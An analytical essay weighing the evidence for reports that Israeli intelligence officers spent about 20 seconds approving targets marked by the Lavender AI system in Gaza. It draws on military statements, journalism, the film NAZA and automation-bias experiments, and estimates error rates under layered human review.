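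This reading fits the example of the rocket commanders but not the phrase about new terrorists, since a search among known militants would not find new ones. The three news reports also paraphrase or translate the colonel's words differently, so a single phrase from one of them should not be given too much weight. On balance, the talk makes the April denial hard to accept as worded. The narrower statement on the later page, that the tools do not select targets autonomously, is consistent with everything the colonel said. The current version of that page does not repeat the denial about prediction.

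His remark about feedback supports the military in one respect. If intelligence officers' judgments improved the algorithm, then in 2021 someone was reviewing its suggestions and telling the developers which were good. Officers who checked only whether a person was male would have had little feedback to give beyond identifying the women among its suggestions.

### Can both accounts be true?

Christopher Elliott, a war crimes researcher, tried to reconcile the two accounts in his Opinio Juris article three weeks after the April reports. He argued that the military was describing what the tools were designed to do and how the process is supposed to work, while the officers were describing how people used the tools during the war. He noted that the military had not explicitly denied the 20-second check. In his view, tools the military built to help analysts became a way of validating targets,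 and the people authorized to approve strikes accepted the software's recommendations with little deliberation.

Elliott pictures Lavender as an information store that shows people of interest on a "layer", perhaps a map or a diagram of personal connections. He compares it to a specialised search engine, which would be a useful starting point if the military had enough analysts to examine each of the 37,000 people it marked. He assumes that people write the criteria and the program finds anyone who matches them. The colonel's tool seems to have done more, because it ranked people by how similar they were to examples.

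Elliott used the military's own announcements to argue that the work was hurried. According to them, it struck 3,600 targets in the first 100 hours of the air campaign, or 36 an hour. Mimran had told him or other writers that at most about 50 lawyers served the command responsible for Gaza, and Elliott guessed that perhaps ten were reviewing targets at any one time. Each lawyer would then have had about 17 minutes per target. +972 Magazine used a lower count of 2,687 targets in five days, which would allow about 27 minutes. Elliott thought careful review was implausible at 17 minutes per target and concluded that the military had skipped important steps.

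Elliott's figures show a fast pace, but they are weak evidence about Lavender. The strikes took place in the first days of the war, well before the approval to adopt Lavender's lists, which Abraham's sources placed about two weeks in. Elliott also acknowledges that some of the targets were probably known military sites. In a reply below the article, Cox, a former military lawyer who had reviewed thousands of target files, added that not every file needs a lawyer's review. He considered reviewing each one good practice where staffing allowed, but not always possible in a large war.

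Elliott and Cox also disagreed about how separate intelligence and operations should be. Mimran and Dahan had described another tool, Fire Factory, as both developing targets and analyzing which weapons to use. Elliott saw a danger that the people carrying out strikes would also influence who became a target. Cox replied that intelligence and operations staff routinely work together, and that separating them would increase the risk to civilians. Close cooperation is compatible with the official procedure as long as the commander makes his own decision, but it makes it less certain that he will assess the evidence independently.

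Cox also objected that Elliott had accepted anonymous testimony with little scrutiny. He thought it equally reasonable to suppose that the Israeli military cares about the law and uses technology to comply with it. Elliott's reconciliation does favour the officers, since it assumes that the military is truthful about its rules and the officers about what happened.

On a reading more favourable to the military, B.'s 20 seconds could be consistent with the official procedure. He may have been the authorised officer who approved a proposal after an analyst had spent much longer on the evidence. In large organisations, it is common for one person to sign off quickly on another's careful work. B. also limited his estimate to "this stage", and the commander's decision came later.

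The rest of the testimony is harder to reconcile with the military's account. Several sources said that confirming a person's sex was the only human check required before the military bombed a junior militant's home, and that officers did not have to look at the raw intelligence. If they are right, no analyst had to do the longer examination. Both accounts could then be true only if the standing rules required an independent examination and some part of the military did not carry it out.

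Abraham's sources said that the military itself gave permission to adopt Lavender's lists after a check of several hundred names. If so, someone with authority would have had to suspend the procedure or issue an order that conflicted with it, which is different from tired officers breaking the rules on their own. The military says that the procedure binds every intelligence officer, and it mentions no exception in either document for junior militants or for the first weeks of the war.

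## How strong is the evidence for the twenty-second claim?

The 20-second claim combines several claims, and the evidence for them ranges from an official acknowledgement to one man's recollection. The table shows a separate grade for each claim.

| Part of the claim | Strength of the evidence | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lavender existed | Conclusive | The military acknowledges a database of that name |
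| It marked people as suspected militants | Strong | Several insiders describe this, and a colonel described a tool of the same kind before the war |
| Some reviews lasted seconds | Fair | B. was describing his own work, but the figure is his alone |
| Reviews this short were general practice | Weak for the time, fair for the kind of check | Several officers said they only had to confirm that a junior militant was male |
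| The review was the last human check before a strike | Weak as worded | B. himself mentioned a later check, though it may not have covered the man's identity |

### One officer and one reporting team

B. was well placed to know how long he spent on a target, even without access to commanders' discussions, and the figure reflects poorly on him. He also does not seem to have been trying to discredit the software, since he told Abraham that he trusted it more than he trusted a grieving soldier.

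However, B. was estimating from memory, and nobody else in the article confirms his figure. Abraham does not say how many officers worked in B.'s operations room or whether the others were as quick.

All of this testimony also reached the public through one journalist, Abraham. In GIJN's *+972 and Local Call*, an article from an international network of investigative reporters, he describes two kinds of source. Some officers believe they took part in crimes and want Israelis to know about it. Others "don't see what's wrong with what they did". The second group's testimony is especially useful because an officer who thinks his work was right has little reason to exaggerate how carelessly he did it. One of the 2024 sources seems to belong to this group. He defended the short check by arguing that a junior militant did not merit an officer's time, which supports the claim that the check was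 short.

A single interviewer can also misunderstand a source, for example about where in the process he worked, and every later retelling would repeat the mistake. Israeli censorship makes such mistakes harder to find. Meron Rapoport, an editor at Local Call, told a GIJN audience that any Israeli report about the army must pass the military censor, who blocked 613 articles in 2023 and interfered with more than 2,700. This might explain why the Lavender article has so few details of units and orders that outsiders could check. The censor's approval does not make the testimony more reliable, because the censor looks for secrets and could approve a false story that contains none.

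The number of marked people is not enough to show how fast the other officers worked. At 20 seconds each, checking 37,000 names would take about 206 hours. At an hour each, it would take 37,000 hours, which 100 officers working 12 hours a day could finish in about a month. The figure of 100 officers is hypothetical, but a large intelligence service could have found that many. The military therefore had a strong reason to shorten the checks, but it could have examined the whole list properly if it had been willing to wait.

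### What other reporters found

Sophia Goodfriend, writing in the London Review of Books in September 2024, also interviewed intelligence veterans, some of whom had served in the autumn of 2023. They confirmed that the military had widely used Lavender, Habsora and "Where's Daddy?" in Gaza. She changed their names, so readers cannot rule out that some had also spoken to Abraham. Still, a second reporter heard directly from insiders that the military used Lavender and that it produced lists of people.

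An analyst referred to as Alon described older tools from his service in the late 2010s. They ranked civilians in the West Bank, many of them minors, by how likely they were to carry out an attack on their own. His account makes the testimony about Lavender more believable, because the military evidently had experience of scoring individuals years before the war, though with different tools.

Her most detailed witness, a reservist she calls David, volunteered for a surveillance unit that began producing targets as soon as the war started. Many of the people it had been watching had no part in Hamas's military operations, but the unit now treated them as possible targets and passed its lists to the air force. David said his superiors "wanted to show success, so they lowered their standards". This supports what B. said about pressure from above. But in David's account, people compiled the lists,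 and he did not say how long they spent on each name.

Goodfriend repeats the time figure, writing that whistleblowers told reporters that commanders had as little as 20 seconds to sign off bombings. She is evidently referring to the reports of April 2024, but she describes several whistleblowers reporting a limit on commanders, whereas B. was one intelligence officer describing how long he chose to spend. A reader who saw both versions could easily count them as two pieces of evidence. The National's *No Other Land directors’ documentary on Israel’s calculated mass killing to premiere* (2026) is closer to the original, with one officer who spent about 20 seconds reviewing each target, but it too only restates the 2024 report.

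In December 2024, the Washington Post reported that the military had once required two pieces of intelligence gathered by people to confirm a prediction by Lavender, and that it lowered the requirement to one at the start of the war. This independently supports the testimony that the military relaxed its checks, but also complicates it, because officers still needed some evidence beyond the prediction. Whether that matters depends on what counted as evidence. An intercepted conversation about a man's role in Hamas would be real evidence of membership, but a male voice on his phone would not. The finding is about how much evidence an officer needed, not how long he took.

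The New York Times focused on the number of civilians that officers could endanger in a strike. The military replied on the IDF website that its regulations never exempt a commander from assessing the proportionality of each attack. A commander makes that assessment after somebody has decided that the target is a militant, so this exchange does not help establish how long that decision took.

### The film *NAZA*

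Abraham and Rachel Szor's documentary premiered at the Venice film festival on 10 September 2026. The festival's entry for the film, La Biennale di Venezia's *Naza* (2026), lists the Guardian as a producer. The newspaper therefore has an interest in defending the film's witnesses, just as the military has an interest in discrediting them.

In *‘NAZA’*, an article for +972 Magazine, Abraham and Szor (2026) write that they interviewed 24 soldiers at night on rooftops in Tel Aviv over three years. Most were intelligence officers who worked behind screens. According to Sales Ross (2026), in *Naza*, a review for the film magazine Little White Lies, the screen stays dark for 75 of the film's 80 minutes. The night hides the speakers' faces, and the filmmakers altered their voices.

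The interviewees had good reason to want anonymity. Columbia Journalism Review's *Collateral Damage* (2026) describes crowds outside the Szor family's home, some of them chanting for the death penalty for "the traitors". The chief of staff, Eyal Zamir, said the army would examine legal action against people involved in the film. But anonymity prevents viewers from checking who is speaking. Abraham and Szor say little about the interviewees' motives because they wanted to keep attention on the victims. That is a reasonable choice for filmmakers, but it makes it harder to judge whether the interviewees might be exaggerating.

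The directors say the film is about orders and policies, not individual soldiers who broke them. They conclude that the killing of civilians was intentional. One officer told them that hundreds of times he had listened to families going about their lives, with a television on or a baby crying, before he cleared the bombing that targeted them. Another interviewee described a strike that commanders expected to kill about 500 civilians. The military denies that it ever planned or approved such a strike.

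The film interviews a man who helped develop Lavender, according to The National's *Naza review* (2026). He admitted that he had been "uncomfortable" and said that somebody else would have done the work if he had not. He can describe Lavender's purpose with more authority than an officer who only saw its lists. However, he may be the same man as one of Abraham's 2024 sources, who had worked with the team that trained Lavender.

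Other interviewees described how the military located people. Internazionale's *Israeli whistleblowers detail Gaza civilian toll in Venice film* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, summarises testimony about an AI-assisted system that drew on data from thousands of hacked phones. Officers said that a child's phone picking up the words "daddy's home" would be enough to trigger an airstrike. Taken literally, this means that an overheard sentence was treated as proof that the father was in the house. The remark leaves open who had decided that he was a militant, and how.

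The film's 24 witnesses may include some or all of the six Lavender sources from 2024. Abraham and Szor write that they had published some of the testimony almost immediately, in articles for +972 Magazine, Local Call and the Guardian, and Tech Times UK's *New Venice Documentary 'NAZA' Exposes Israel's Targeting Systems in Gaza* (2026) also describes the film as drawing partly on earlier investigative reporting. Abraham and Szor do not say whose testimony it was, so B. may or may not be in the film. Together, the two works have between 24 witnesses, if all six Lavender sources are in the film, and 30, if none are. A statement that appears in both an article and the film may therefore come from one person who spoke once.

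*NAZA* does not seem to have added another figure for review time. Ben Kimon reports that the military answered the film in seven points on 1 October. They cover the 500-civilian strike, fixed limits on civilian deaths, evacuation warnings and the use of AI, among other things, but not how long anyone spent on a target. This is only weak evidence that the film gave no new figure, because the military had not answered the 20-second claim in 2024 either.

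### The dispute over the interviewees

The military has described the interviewees in ways that are hard to reconcile. In a statement on the IDF website on 11 September 2026, it said that nobody could verify their identities, or even whether they had served in the military. Three days later, Ynet's *IDF rejects NAZA claim it approved Gaza strike risking 500 civilian deaths* (2026) reported that the military had raised the same objection about the man who described the 500-civilian strike. But on 24 September, a military official said in i24NEWS's *IDF* (2026) that targeting has seven stages, and that all the interviewees had served in the first and had no access to the others.

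It is unclear how the official knew where all 24 people had worked if the military could not establish whether they had served. He may have inferred it from what they described. But he acknowledged that the military had not seen the full film and was relying on viewers, a representative at a screening, press coverage and the filmmakers' statements.

In its more cautious statement of 1 October, the military said that the interviewees "usually" referred to the initial stages, which allows for exceptions. Shapiro (2026) reports in *NAZA used Gaza war evidence from staff not fully qualified to testify* that the military also complained that the filmmakers had left out many of the people who plan strikes, review their legality and approve or reject them. Such people would have been important witnesses, because intelligence officers often cannot know what a lawyer later advised or which bomb a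 planner chose. But B. witnessed his own review time directly, so the objection has much less force against that part of the testimony.

The Guardian replied on the same day. It rejected the description of the interviewees as junior officers from the early stages, and said they included people involved in intelligence, operations and "final authorisation". According to Maariv's *אחרי תגובת צה"ל*, a Hebrew news report on the reply, the Guardian also relied on classified documents and more than 100 sources. Arab News' *‘NAZA’ team spoke to more than 100 sources for film* (2026) gives the same number. Having so many sources may have helped the team confirm that its witnesses were genuine and that their accounts agreed, but it does not mean that 100 people confirmed the 20-second check.

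Mark Zlochin doubts the Guardian's answer. In *NAZA documentary twists IDF safeguards for civilians into a blood libel* (2026), he points out that the newspaper's own headlines had presented the witnesses as intelligence officers, and that the directors say most of them were. But "most" of 24 people could be as few as 13, leaving 11 who were not, so the Guardian's statement is compatible with the directors'. It is harder to tell what the Guardian meant by "final authorisation", which could mean a commander's decision to strike or an intelligence officer's last approval of a target before the file goes to the planners.

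Zlochin's main example depends on the same distinction. In an interview about the film, Abraham said that intelligence officers could hear babies crying in a house and "still order another strike". Zlochin replies that intelligence officers do not order strikes. He regards their work as only the first step, and adds that the military deployed around 100 lawyers within hours of the October attack to review strikes. If he is right about the procedure, Abraham was wrong to say "order". The officer who told the filmmakers about giving clearance could still have been telling the truth, because a strike may need both an intelligence officer's clearance and a commander's order.

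Intelligence work also continues after the first stage. By the official's own account to i24NEWS, somebody checks additional surveillance or intelligence in the sixth stage, shortly before the strike. An intelligence soldier listening to a phone at that moment would be taking part late in the process. The fact that a witness worked in intelligence therefore does not show that he saw only the beginning.

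Two reserve lieutenant colonels have criticised the film from professional experience, including Sarit Zehavi, who helped develop the military's process for estimating civilian harm. In *The truth about ‘Naza,’ or collateral damage*, Zehavi (2026) argues that the filmmakers misinterpreted careful efforts to prevent civilian deaths. Zlochin reports her view that the process exists to reduce casualties, since an estimate can lead planners to change the weapon, warn residents or cancel the strike. Zehavi is a strong witness on the purpose of these estimates, but they have no bearing on how well B. checked the target's identity.

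The other is Yair Miron, who, according to Zlochin, wrote a detailed rebuttal based on strike discussions he experienced during the war. Like the military, he distinguishes the intelligence assessment from the decision to strike. Miron gives his name, so readers can hold him accountable for what he wrote in a way they cannot with Abraham's witnesses. His experience is good evidence that officers discussed some strikes rather than approving them automatically. However, it does not show how officers handled other strikes, and the testimony about seconds-long checks concerns the homes of junior militants, where the sources said the military had decided to save effort.

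i24NEWS's *'The tragic consequences of war do not justify distorting the facts'* (2026) reports the military's objection that the film cites no directives or records from the time, and that its accounts of strikes lack dates, places and casualty figures. These gaps seriously weaken the film as evidence. The Guardian's statement about classified documents does not fill them, since the newspaper may hold documents that the film never shows. Documents on surveillance or civilian casualties might also not record how long officers spent on each name.

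### Marking a target or authorising a strike?

The military's list of seven stages makes it possible to ask more precisely what B. was doing, because it has two separate intelligence stages. Analysts first gather and cross-reference information. A different intelligence officer then verifies it and decides whether to designate the target. B. could have spent his 20 seconds on any of three tasks:

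- **Proposing a target.** A second intelligence officer should then have verified the name after him, and the total time spent on the man's identity would be longer than 20 seconds.
- **Designating a target.** B. would then have been the last person whose job was to establish that the man was a militant, although planners, lawyers and a commander still had work to do.
- **Authorising the strike.** No further human decision would then have been necessary before the air force attacked.

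B. mentions a later collateral damage check, which is strong evidence that the twenty seconds did not cover authorising the strike. Goodfriend's version suggests that they did, but she cites no new witness who timed a commander's decision.

Designating a target fits the rest of B.'s testimony better than proposing one. He called himself "a stamp of approval", which normally means approving a proposal from elsewhere, and here the proposal seems to have come from Lavender. If officers had permission to adopt Lavender's lists automatically, as the sources said, the software was doing much of the work the military assigns to analysts in the first stage, and B. was completing the second in 20 seconds. Abraham also describes him as a senior officer, which is consistent with having the power to approve a name.

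A reasonable objection to this reading is that an officer in the middle of a long process may mistake the end of his own work for the end of all checking. B. might have passed a name on, heard later that the house had been bombed, and never learned that somebody had examined the evidence again in between. The military official made a similar argument to i24NEWS about civilian casualties, suggesting that an interviewee had seen a number above which a more senior commander had to approve a strike, and had taken it for permission to kill that many people.

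Several sources, not only B., said that the check of a person's sex was the only one required. Their agreement makes it less likely that B. simply misunderstood, but it is not conclusive, because they may all have worked in similar posts and missed the same things. The available testimony gives fair support to the claim that for some junior militants, during some weeks of the war, B.'s check was the last time anyone examined whether the target was a militant. It gives little support to the broader claim that nobody checked anything afterwards.

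### The records that would settle it

The military holds most of the records needed to check the claim, if they survive. Databases commonly log who opens an entry and when. If the military's systems did so in October and November 2023, an auditor could measure how long each officer took between opening a marked person's entry and approving him as a target. The times for all officers would show whether 20 seconds was typical or B. was unusually quick.

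The times alone could mislead, because they would understate the review if an officer had already studied a man's file on another system and overstate it if he left his desk with an entry open. The auditor would also need the target files for a random sample of the junior militants whose homes the air force bombed. Each file should identify the people who proposed, verified and approved the target, and the evidence they had. If the files show that a second intelligence officer regularly recorded his own reasons for believing that a man was a militant, B.'s check was not the last one on identity. If they contain only a score and a note that the voice was male, B.'s account would be hard to dispute.

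A third important document is the permission to adopt Lavender's lists, if anyone put it in writing. Its wording would show whether officers still had to examine the evidence for each name, and its date would help resolve the sources' disagreement about which weeks the practice covered. If the permission was only spoken, the target rooms' message logs might contain a record of it.

The military said in its seven-point reply that its assessments after strikes had led to reviews of hundreds of incidents. If the air force killed the wrong man, those reviews could help identify who had approved the strike on him. They would probably miss many such cases, because Abraham's sources said the military had stopped checking whom it had killed in strikes on junior militants.

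The Guardian could also help by publishing any documents it holds on approval procedures, with sensitive details removed, or by letting an independent reviewer confirm B.'s post and dates of service without revealing his name.

The military's complaint that the film lacks names and dates is fair when it has to investigate a particular strike. But it can check review times without them, because the logs and files would cover every officer who approved a marked person, whether or not he spoke to a journalist. The military also didn't need a copy of the film to check review times. Columbia Journalism Review, citing the newspaper Haaretz, reported in September that the military had not opened an investigation into *NAZA* because its officials had not seen it, but the 20-second claim had by then been public for more than two years.

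## How much can a reviewer catch in twenty seconds?

The review that B. described can be judged like a medical screening test, by how many cases it finds, how many it misses and how much work it takes. Its yield is the number of false positives it removes, meaning people the software wrongly marked as militants. Three numbers in the calculations below come from the testimony: 37,000 marked people, an error rate of about 10 percent, and 20 seconds per check. All the others are assumptions.

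### The hours of work

Half an hour would let an officer read a short file and follow up a doubt or two. At half an hour each, 37,000 reviews would take 18,500 hours, which is 90 times the 206 hours needed at 20 seconds each. Twenty officers doing nothing else for ten hours a day would finish the 20-second checks in about a day and the half-hour reviews in about three months.

The military needed to review only the people it was about to attack. It did not have to spend three months reviewing the whole list first, which would have been too long for a campaign that lasted weeks. The air force can attack only so many targets in a day, and by +972 Magazine's count it struck about 429 a day in the first five weeks. Even if all of these had been people marked by Lavender, which is certainly an overestimate, half-hour reviews would have taken about 215 hours a day, or 22 officers working ten-hour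 shifts. At 20 seconds each, one officer could have done them in less than two and a half hours.

The Targets Administrative Division alone had hundreds of soldiers, so finding 22 reviewers does not seem impossible, although they would have needed Arabic and intelligence training. Officers also did not always have to hurry after an alert from "Where's Daddy?". In the case where a man came home at eight in the evening and the bomb fell at three in the morning, they had seven hours, enough for 14 half-hour reviews.

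Software can also save labour without shortening the human decision. *What is Human in Judgment* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) describes the Maven Smart System, an American tool that combines battlefield data and helps identify targets. Twenty people in the US Army's 18th Airborne Corps used it to match the performance of a targeting cell that had needed more than 2,000 support staff in the Iraq war. If most of that saving comes from collecting and sorting information, each officer can still spend as long on the final judgment as before.

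### Ten percent of 37,000

If 10 percent of the 37,000 marked people were false positives, the list wrongly included 3,700 people. This estimate applies the rate from the early sample to the list at its largest, but the staff may have drawn that sample from a different, shorter list.

The sample also leaves some uncertainty because of chance. Abraham's sources said only that it contained several hundred people. If it contained 300 and the checkers judged 30 to be wrong, the standard error, a measure of how much such a result varies from sample to sample, is the square root of 0.1 × 0.9 ÷ 300, or about 1.7 percentage points. The usual 95 percent interval extends about two standard errors either way, from 6.6 to 13.4 percent. For 37,000 people, that is roughly 2,400 to 5,000 false positives. A sample of 600 would narrow the range to between 2,800 and 4,600, but no sample size would correct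 for checkers who counted the wrong people as militants.

A sample can help a commander decide whether a list is good enough for some purpose, but it barely improves the list. If the staff removed the 30 wrong people they had found in the sample, about 3,670 more would remain among the 36,700 people nobody had checked. The error rate does not show which ones they are, so an officer needs evidence that distinguishes a militant from his neighbour, such as what the man says on the phone or what an informant reports about him.

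The average error rate can also hide large differences within the list, which matter when officers move the threshold. In the invented example used earlier, 10,000 people scored above 90 and another 15,000 scored between 80 and 90. If 10 percent of the higher group and 25 percent of the lower group are false positives, lowering the threshold from 90 to 80 raises the number of false positives from 1,000 to 4,750 and the error rate from 10 to 19 percent. Anyone who still relied on the old sample would expect only 2,500 false positives, which is 2,250 too few.

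The military could have found this out by reviewing a fresh sample of 300 people for half an hour each. That would take 150 hours, less than the 206 hours needed to check everybody for 20 seconds.

### What the check of sex removes

If 100 of 1,000 marked people are false positives, and 10 of those are women, an officer who removes the ten women leaves 990 people, including 90 false positives. The error rate falls from 10 percent to about 9.1 percent, and the odds that a marked person is a militant rise from 9:1 to 10:1. Hearing a male voice adds little information because 90 of the 100 false positives are also men.

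The result depends heavily on the assumed share of women among the false positives. If Lavender's mistakes were spread evenly across the adult population, about half would be women, and the check would lower the error rate to about 5.3 percent. An even spread seems unlikely, because the program was trained on male militants and searched for people who resembled them. If all of the false positives were men, the check would remove nobody.

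An officer needs about five and a half hours for 1,000 quick checks and finds ten of the 100 errors, or one every 33 minutes. If a half-hour review found 70 of the errors, the 1,000 reviews would take 500 hours, or about seven hours per error, so the quick check would be about 13 times as productive. That is a good reason to run the quick check first, but not to stop there, because it leaves 90 false positives on the list and the longer review would leave 30. Stopping there saves the military time, but the marked men and the people who live with them bear the harm from the 60 additional mistakes.

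*Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) helps explain which errors remain. Wolf divides the process into stages at which a military can reduce the risk of attacking a civilian, using the reports on Lavender as an illustration without assuming they are accurate. People first decide which class of persons is a lawful target. They or their software then sort individuals into or out of that class, and finally somebody must identify and find the individual. The table applies these stages to mistakes that Abraham's sources described.

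| Stage | Example of a mistake | What could reveal it |
|---|---|---|
| Deciding who counts as a target | The definition is so broad that it includes a police officer or rescue worker | Evidence of his job, and a clear rule on whether it makes him a target |
| Sorting people into the class | A man shares a militant's name and nickname, or has similar calling habits | Evidence of what he does, such as the content of his calls |
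| Identifying the person | A militant has given his phone to his brother | A comparison with an earlier recording of the militant's voice |
| Finding the person | The man has left the house since the alert | A new check of the phone's location and of the house |

Hearing a male voice does not rule out any of the mistakes in the table. Comparing recordings might take hardly longer than B.'s check, since he was apparently listening to the voice anyway. But he would need a recording that the military knew to be the militant's.

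### How people treat a machine's advice

An officer with better evidence might still defer to the software, a tendency known as automation bias. Researchers who have tested for it distinguish errors of omission, in which a person overlooks a problem because the machine raised no alert, from errors of commission, in which a person follows the machine's wrong advice. The Lavender testimony is about errors of commission.

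The study that most closely resembles the Gaza case found no automation bias. For *Black Box Warfare* (2026), published in the Journal of Conflict Resolution, the Israeli legal scholar Yahli Shereshevsky and two colleagues built a close replica of a real targeting tool and tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments. In *The Effect of Military AI on Contemporary Battlefields* (2026), Shereshevsky reports that participants were more willing to approve a strike when the information came from human intelligence officers than when it came from software, especially when they expected many civilian deaths. This reluctance to accept a machine's advice is called algorithm aversion. Shereshevsky criticises legal scholars for repeating the claim about rubber-stamping without evidence, but warns that his own work is a single study with clear limitations.

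The experiment matters because its participants came from the military in question. But it compares trust in software with trust in colleagues, and a soldier can trust software less and still approve nearly everything it proposes. If he approves 95 of 100 proposals from colleagues and 85 of 100 from software, he is averse to the algorithm but will probably still approve many of its mistakes.

More detailed information closed the gap between the two groups. According to the study's abstract, reproduced in Schneier on Security's *AI for Military Support* (2026), features that explain the software's recommendation also led participants to evaluate it more thoughtfully. If the testimony about Lavender is right, the officers' routine did not include this information.

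Two other experiments gave people only seconds to judge. The earlier one, *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023), surveyed about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants learned to tell friendly from enemy aircraft by the taper of the wings and the shapes of the wing tips and tail. After five practice rounds, they had either 10 or 7 seconds to identify each of ten aircraft. An "AI algorithm" or a "human analyst" then gave them advice that was right or wrong at random, and they could change their answer.

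Participants changed their answer in 23 percent of cases, and about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds gave them less time but also hid more of the aircraft, so the experiment cannot separate the two effects. Changing an answer was not always a mistake, since some of the advice was right. People with a moderate background in AI were the most likely to follow the algorithm, and those who knew most about AI were the least likely.

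In May 2025, Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin gave the same task to 236 cadets at the US Military Academy at West Point and compared the results with those of 702 people from the earlier survey who were of similar age and had attended university. In the easier rounds, where participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the answer, the cadets switched to a wrong answer on the AI's advice in 3.9 percent of trials and the public in 9.0 percent. These percentages are out of all trials in those rounds, including those in which the advice was right. The researchers' model predicts that 8.3 percent of the cadets and 18.2 percent of the public would follow the advice when it was wrong.

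The cadets did well for people with ten seconds or less, but they had an advantage over B. because they made up their own minds before hearing the advice, while he started with a person Lavender had already marked. The result also leaves out cadets whose first answer matched the incorrect advice.

The cadets changed their answers in 8.5 percent of cases when they read that the adviser had undergone extensive testing, and in 4.6 percent when they read that testing was still under way. Hearing that Lavender was right nine times in ten in an early sample could have had a similar effect on Israeli officers. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review of earlier research in which people made more errors of this kind with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. An officer who finds that nine in ten entries are correct may stop expecting errors.

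In a footnote, Kahn and colleagues say that the initial reports of officers having only seconds to decide were likely incorrect, and that the use of Lavender reflected the confidence levels commanders accepted. They cite the Washington Post's December 2024 investigation, but its relevant finding was about evidence, not time. They make a stronger point in their conclusion, which is that if an organisation instructs staff in its procedures to trust a program more than its accuracy warrants, the resulting errors come from that decision and not from automation bias. This fits the testimony well, since the sources said officers had to treat a mark essentially as an order.

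Participants deferred much more often when they could no longer see the evidence. Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, showed 135 people a series of eight images for 0.65 seconds each, all marked with a symbol for enemies or civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and participants had to recall which symbol it had carried. A robot disagreed with them in half of the trials, whether or not they were right, and they reversed their answer in 58.3 percent of those trials. Their initial answers were right in 72.1 percent of trials, but only 53.8 percent were right after the robot disagreed, barely better than chance.

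Holbrook and colleagues did not intend to copy real military procedures, and remembering symbols is very different from analysing intelligence. However, the experiment resembles the testimony in two ways. Participants never learned whether they had been right, much as Israeli officers often did not learn whom a strike had killed. They were also more likely to reverse their answers when they were unsure. Those who did so had rated their initial confidence at about 49 out of 100, compared with about 66 for those who kept their answers.

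An experiment with doctors gives better evidence about time pressure. Rosbach, Ammeling and colleagues (2026), in *Stuck on Suggestions*, asked 28 pathology experts to estimate the share of tumour cells in 20 images. The experts first worked alone, then repeated the task at least two weeks later with an AI's estimates. Both times, they had a time limit for half of the images. The AI improved their results overall, but in about 7 percent of cases they gave up a correct estimate because of a wrong one from the AI. The time limit made these errors larger but not more frequent. More experienced experts relied less on the AI.

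Results also depend on who takes part in an experiment. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) counts nine studies that found automation bias and four that did not. Five of the nine used paid online workers on tasks in which they had no stake or expertise. Where experts did work resembling their real jobs, the evidence of automation bias was much weaker or absent. Intelligence officers may therefore reverse their judgments less often than Holbrook's participants did. The experiments support the narrower conclusion that trained people reject much of the wrong advice they receive when they can check it against evidence. The officers who handled junior militants reportedly did not have to look at any evidence.

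### When seconds are enough

The cadets' results also suggest that a short review is not necessarily a bad one. They had at most 10 seconds, and most resisted wrong advice because the decisive features were on the screen and they knew where to look. An Australian experiment, described in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, supports this. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues asked people whether to shoot in simulated battlefield scenes, with and without software that labelled objects on the screen. The labels made no significant difference to participants' choices in simple scenes, where they trusted their own eyes.

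Seconds can be enough in at least three situations:

- **The reviewer confirms one clear fact.** He can quickly compare the coordinates in a strike order with those in the target file.
- **Somebody else has already assembled the evidence.** If an analyst has spent a day on a file, a senior officer may need only a moment to see that it contains the required sources and a reasoned conclusion.
- **Thorough checks follow.** A quick filter at the start does little harm if later reviewers examine everyone who passes it.

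Mimran told SIGNAL Media that he had taken part in deliberations after a system located a target, in which a team of experts weighed the intelligence and the risks, military benefit and legality of an attack. He was discussing Habsora, and his account does not establish that anyone deliberated this way about a junior militant marked by Lavender.

B.'s check was also of one clear fact, and 20 seconds is plenty of time to recognise a male voice. But a male voice is such weak evidence of membership that his check would be adequate only in combination with one of the other two situations.

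More human judgment does not always protect civilians either. In 1988 the American warship Vincennes shot down Iran Air Flight 655. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as a civilian airliner, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification. An officer who examined Lavender's entries for longer would still sometimes make mistakes, which is why the half-hour review above finds only 70 of the 100 errors.

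A very short review is therefore strong evidence that the reviewer did not study the file at that moment, but a long one is only weak evidence that he studied it well. At an assumed reading speed of 240 words a minute, an officer can read about 80 words in 20 seconds, which is enough for a name, an age and a sentence of explanation, but far too little for the transcript of a conversation. More time does not ensure better judgment. Holbrook's participants could deliberate for as long as they liked over the final image, and most of them still deferred to a robot whose advice was random. An officer who had only a score and a male voice to review would know little more after half an hour than B. knew after 20 seconds.

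A better measure would be the share of errors that reviewers catch in cases with known correct answers. The military has not published this figure for Lavender.

### Several checks in a row

Wolf notes Israel's argument that the broader targeting process verifies targets just as it would without AI. Whether the additional checks help depends on whether they are independent, meaning that an error one check misses is no harder for another to catch than any other error.

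The miss rates of independent checks multiply, so if two checks each catch half of the errors, a quarter get past both. The table starts with 100 false positives and assumes each new check catches half of the errors it can detect.

| Kind of checks | After one check | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each uses separate evidence | 50 | 25 | 12.5 |
| All share data that hide 40 of the errors | 70 | 55 | 47.5 |
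| Each repeats the first check exactly | 50 | 50 | 50 |

With shared data, the number of errors cannot fall below 40, however many people sign the file. Suppose the database still links a phone to a militant who has given it to his brother. Lavender scores the militant using the brother's calls, "Where's Daddy?" tracks the brother to his home, and an analyst who opens the same database entry sees the militant's name. The three results match because they all rely on the same outdated link. A photograph of the person carrying the phone could expose the mistake because it does not come from that entry.

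RUSI's *Israel's Targeting AI* reports that the military's stated goal is a "complete match" between Habsora's recommendation and a human analyst's before a strike. A match is worth much less if the analyst saw Habsora's recommendation first than if he had already reached his own conclusion from other evidence. Rosbach and colleagues found that an AI's estimate influenced experts' final answers almost as much as the experts' own earlier estimates did, and that its influence grew under time pressure.

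Some later stages do not check whether the target has been correctly identified. Suppose that 1,000 people are marked, 100 of them are false positives, and planners and commanders cancel 5 percent of strikes because too many civilians are nearby. The cancellations spare 50 of the marked people, about five of whom are false positives. This saves lives, including those of people in the surrounding homes, but about 10 percent of the remaining 950 are still false positives.

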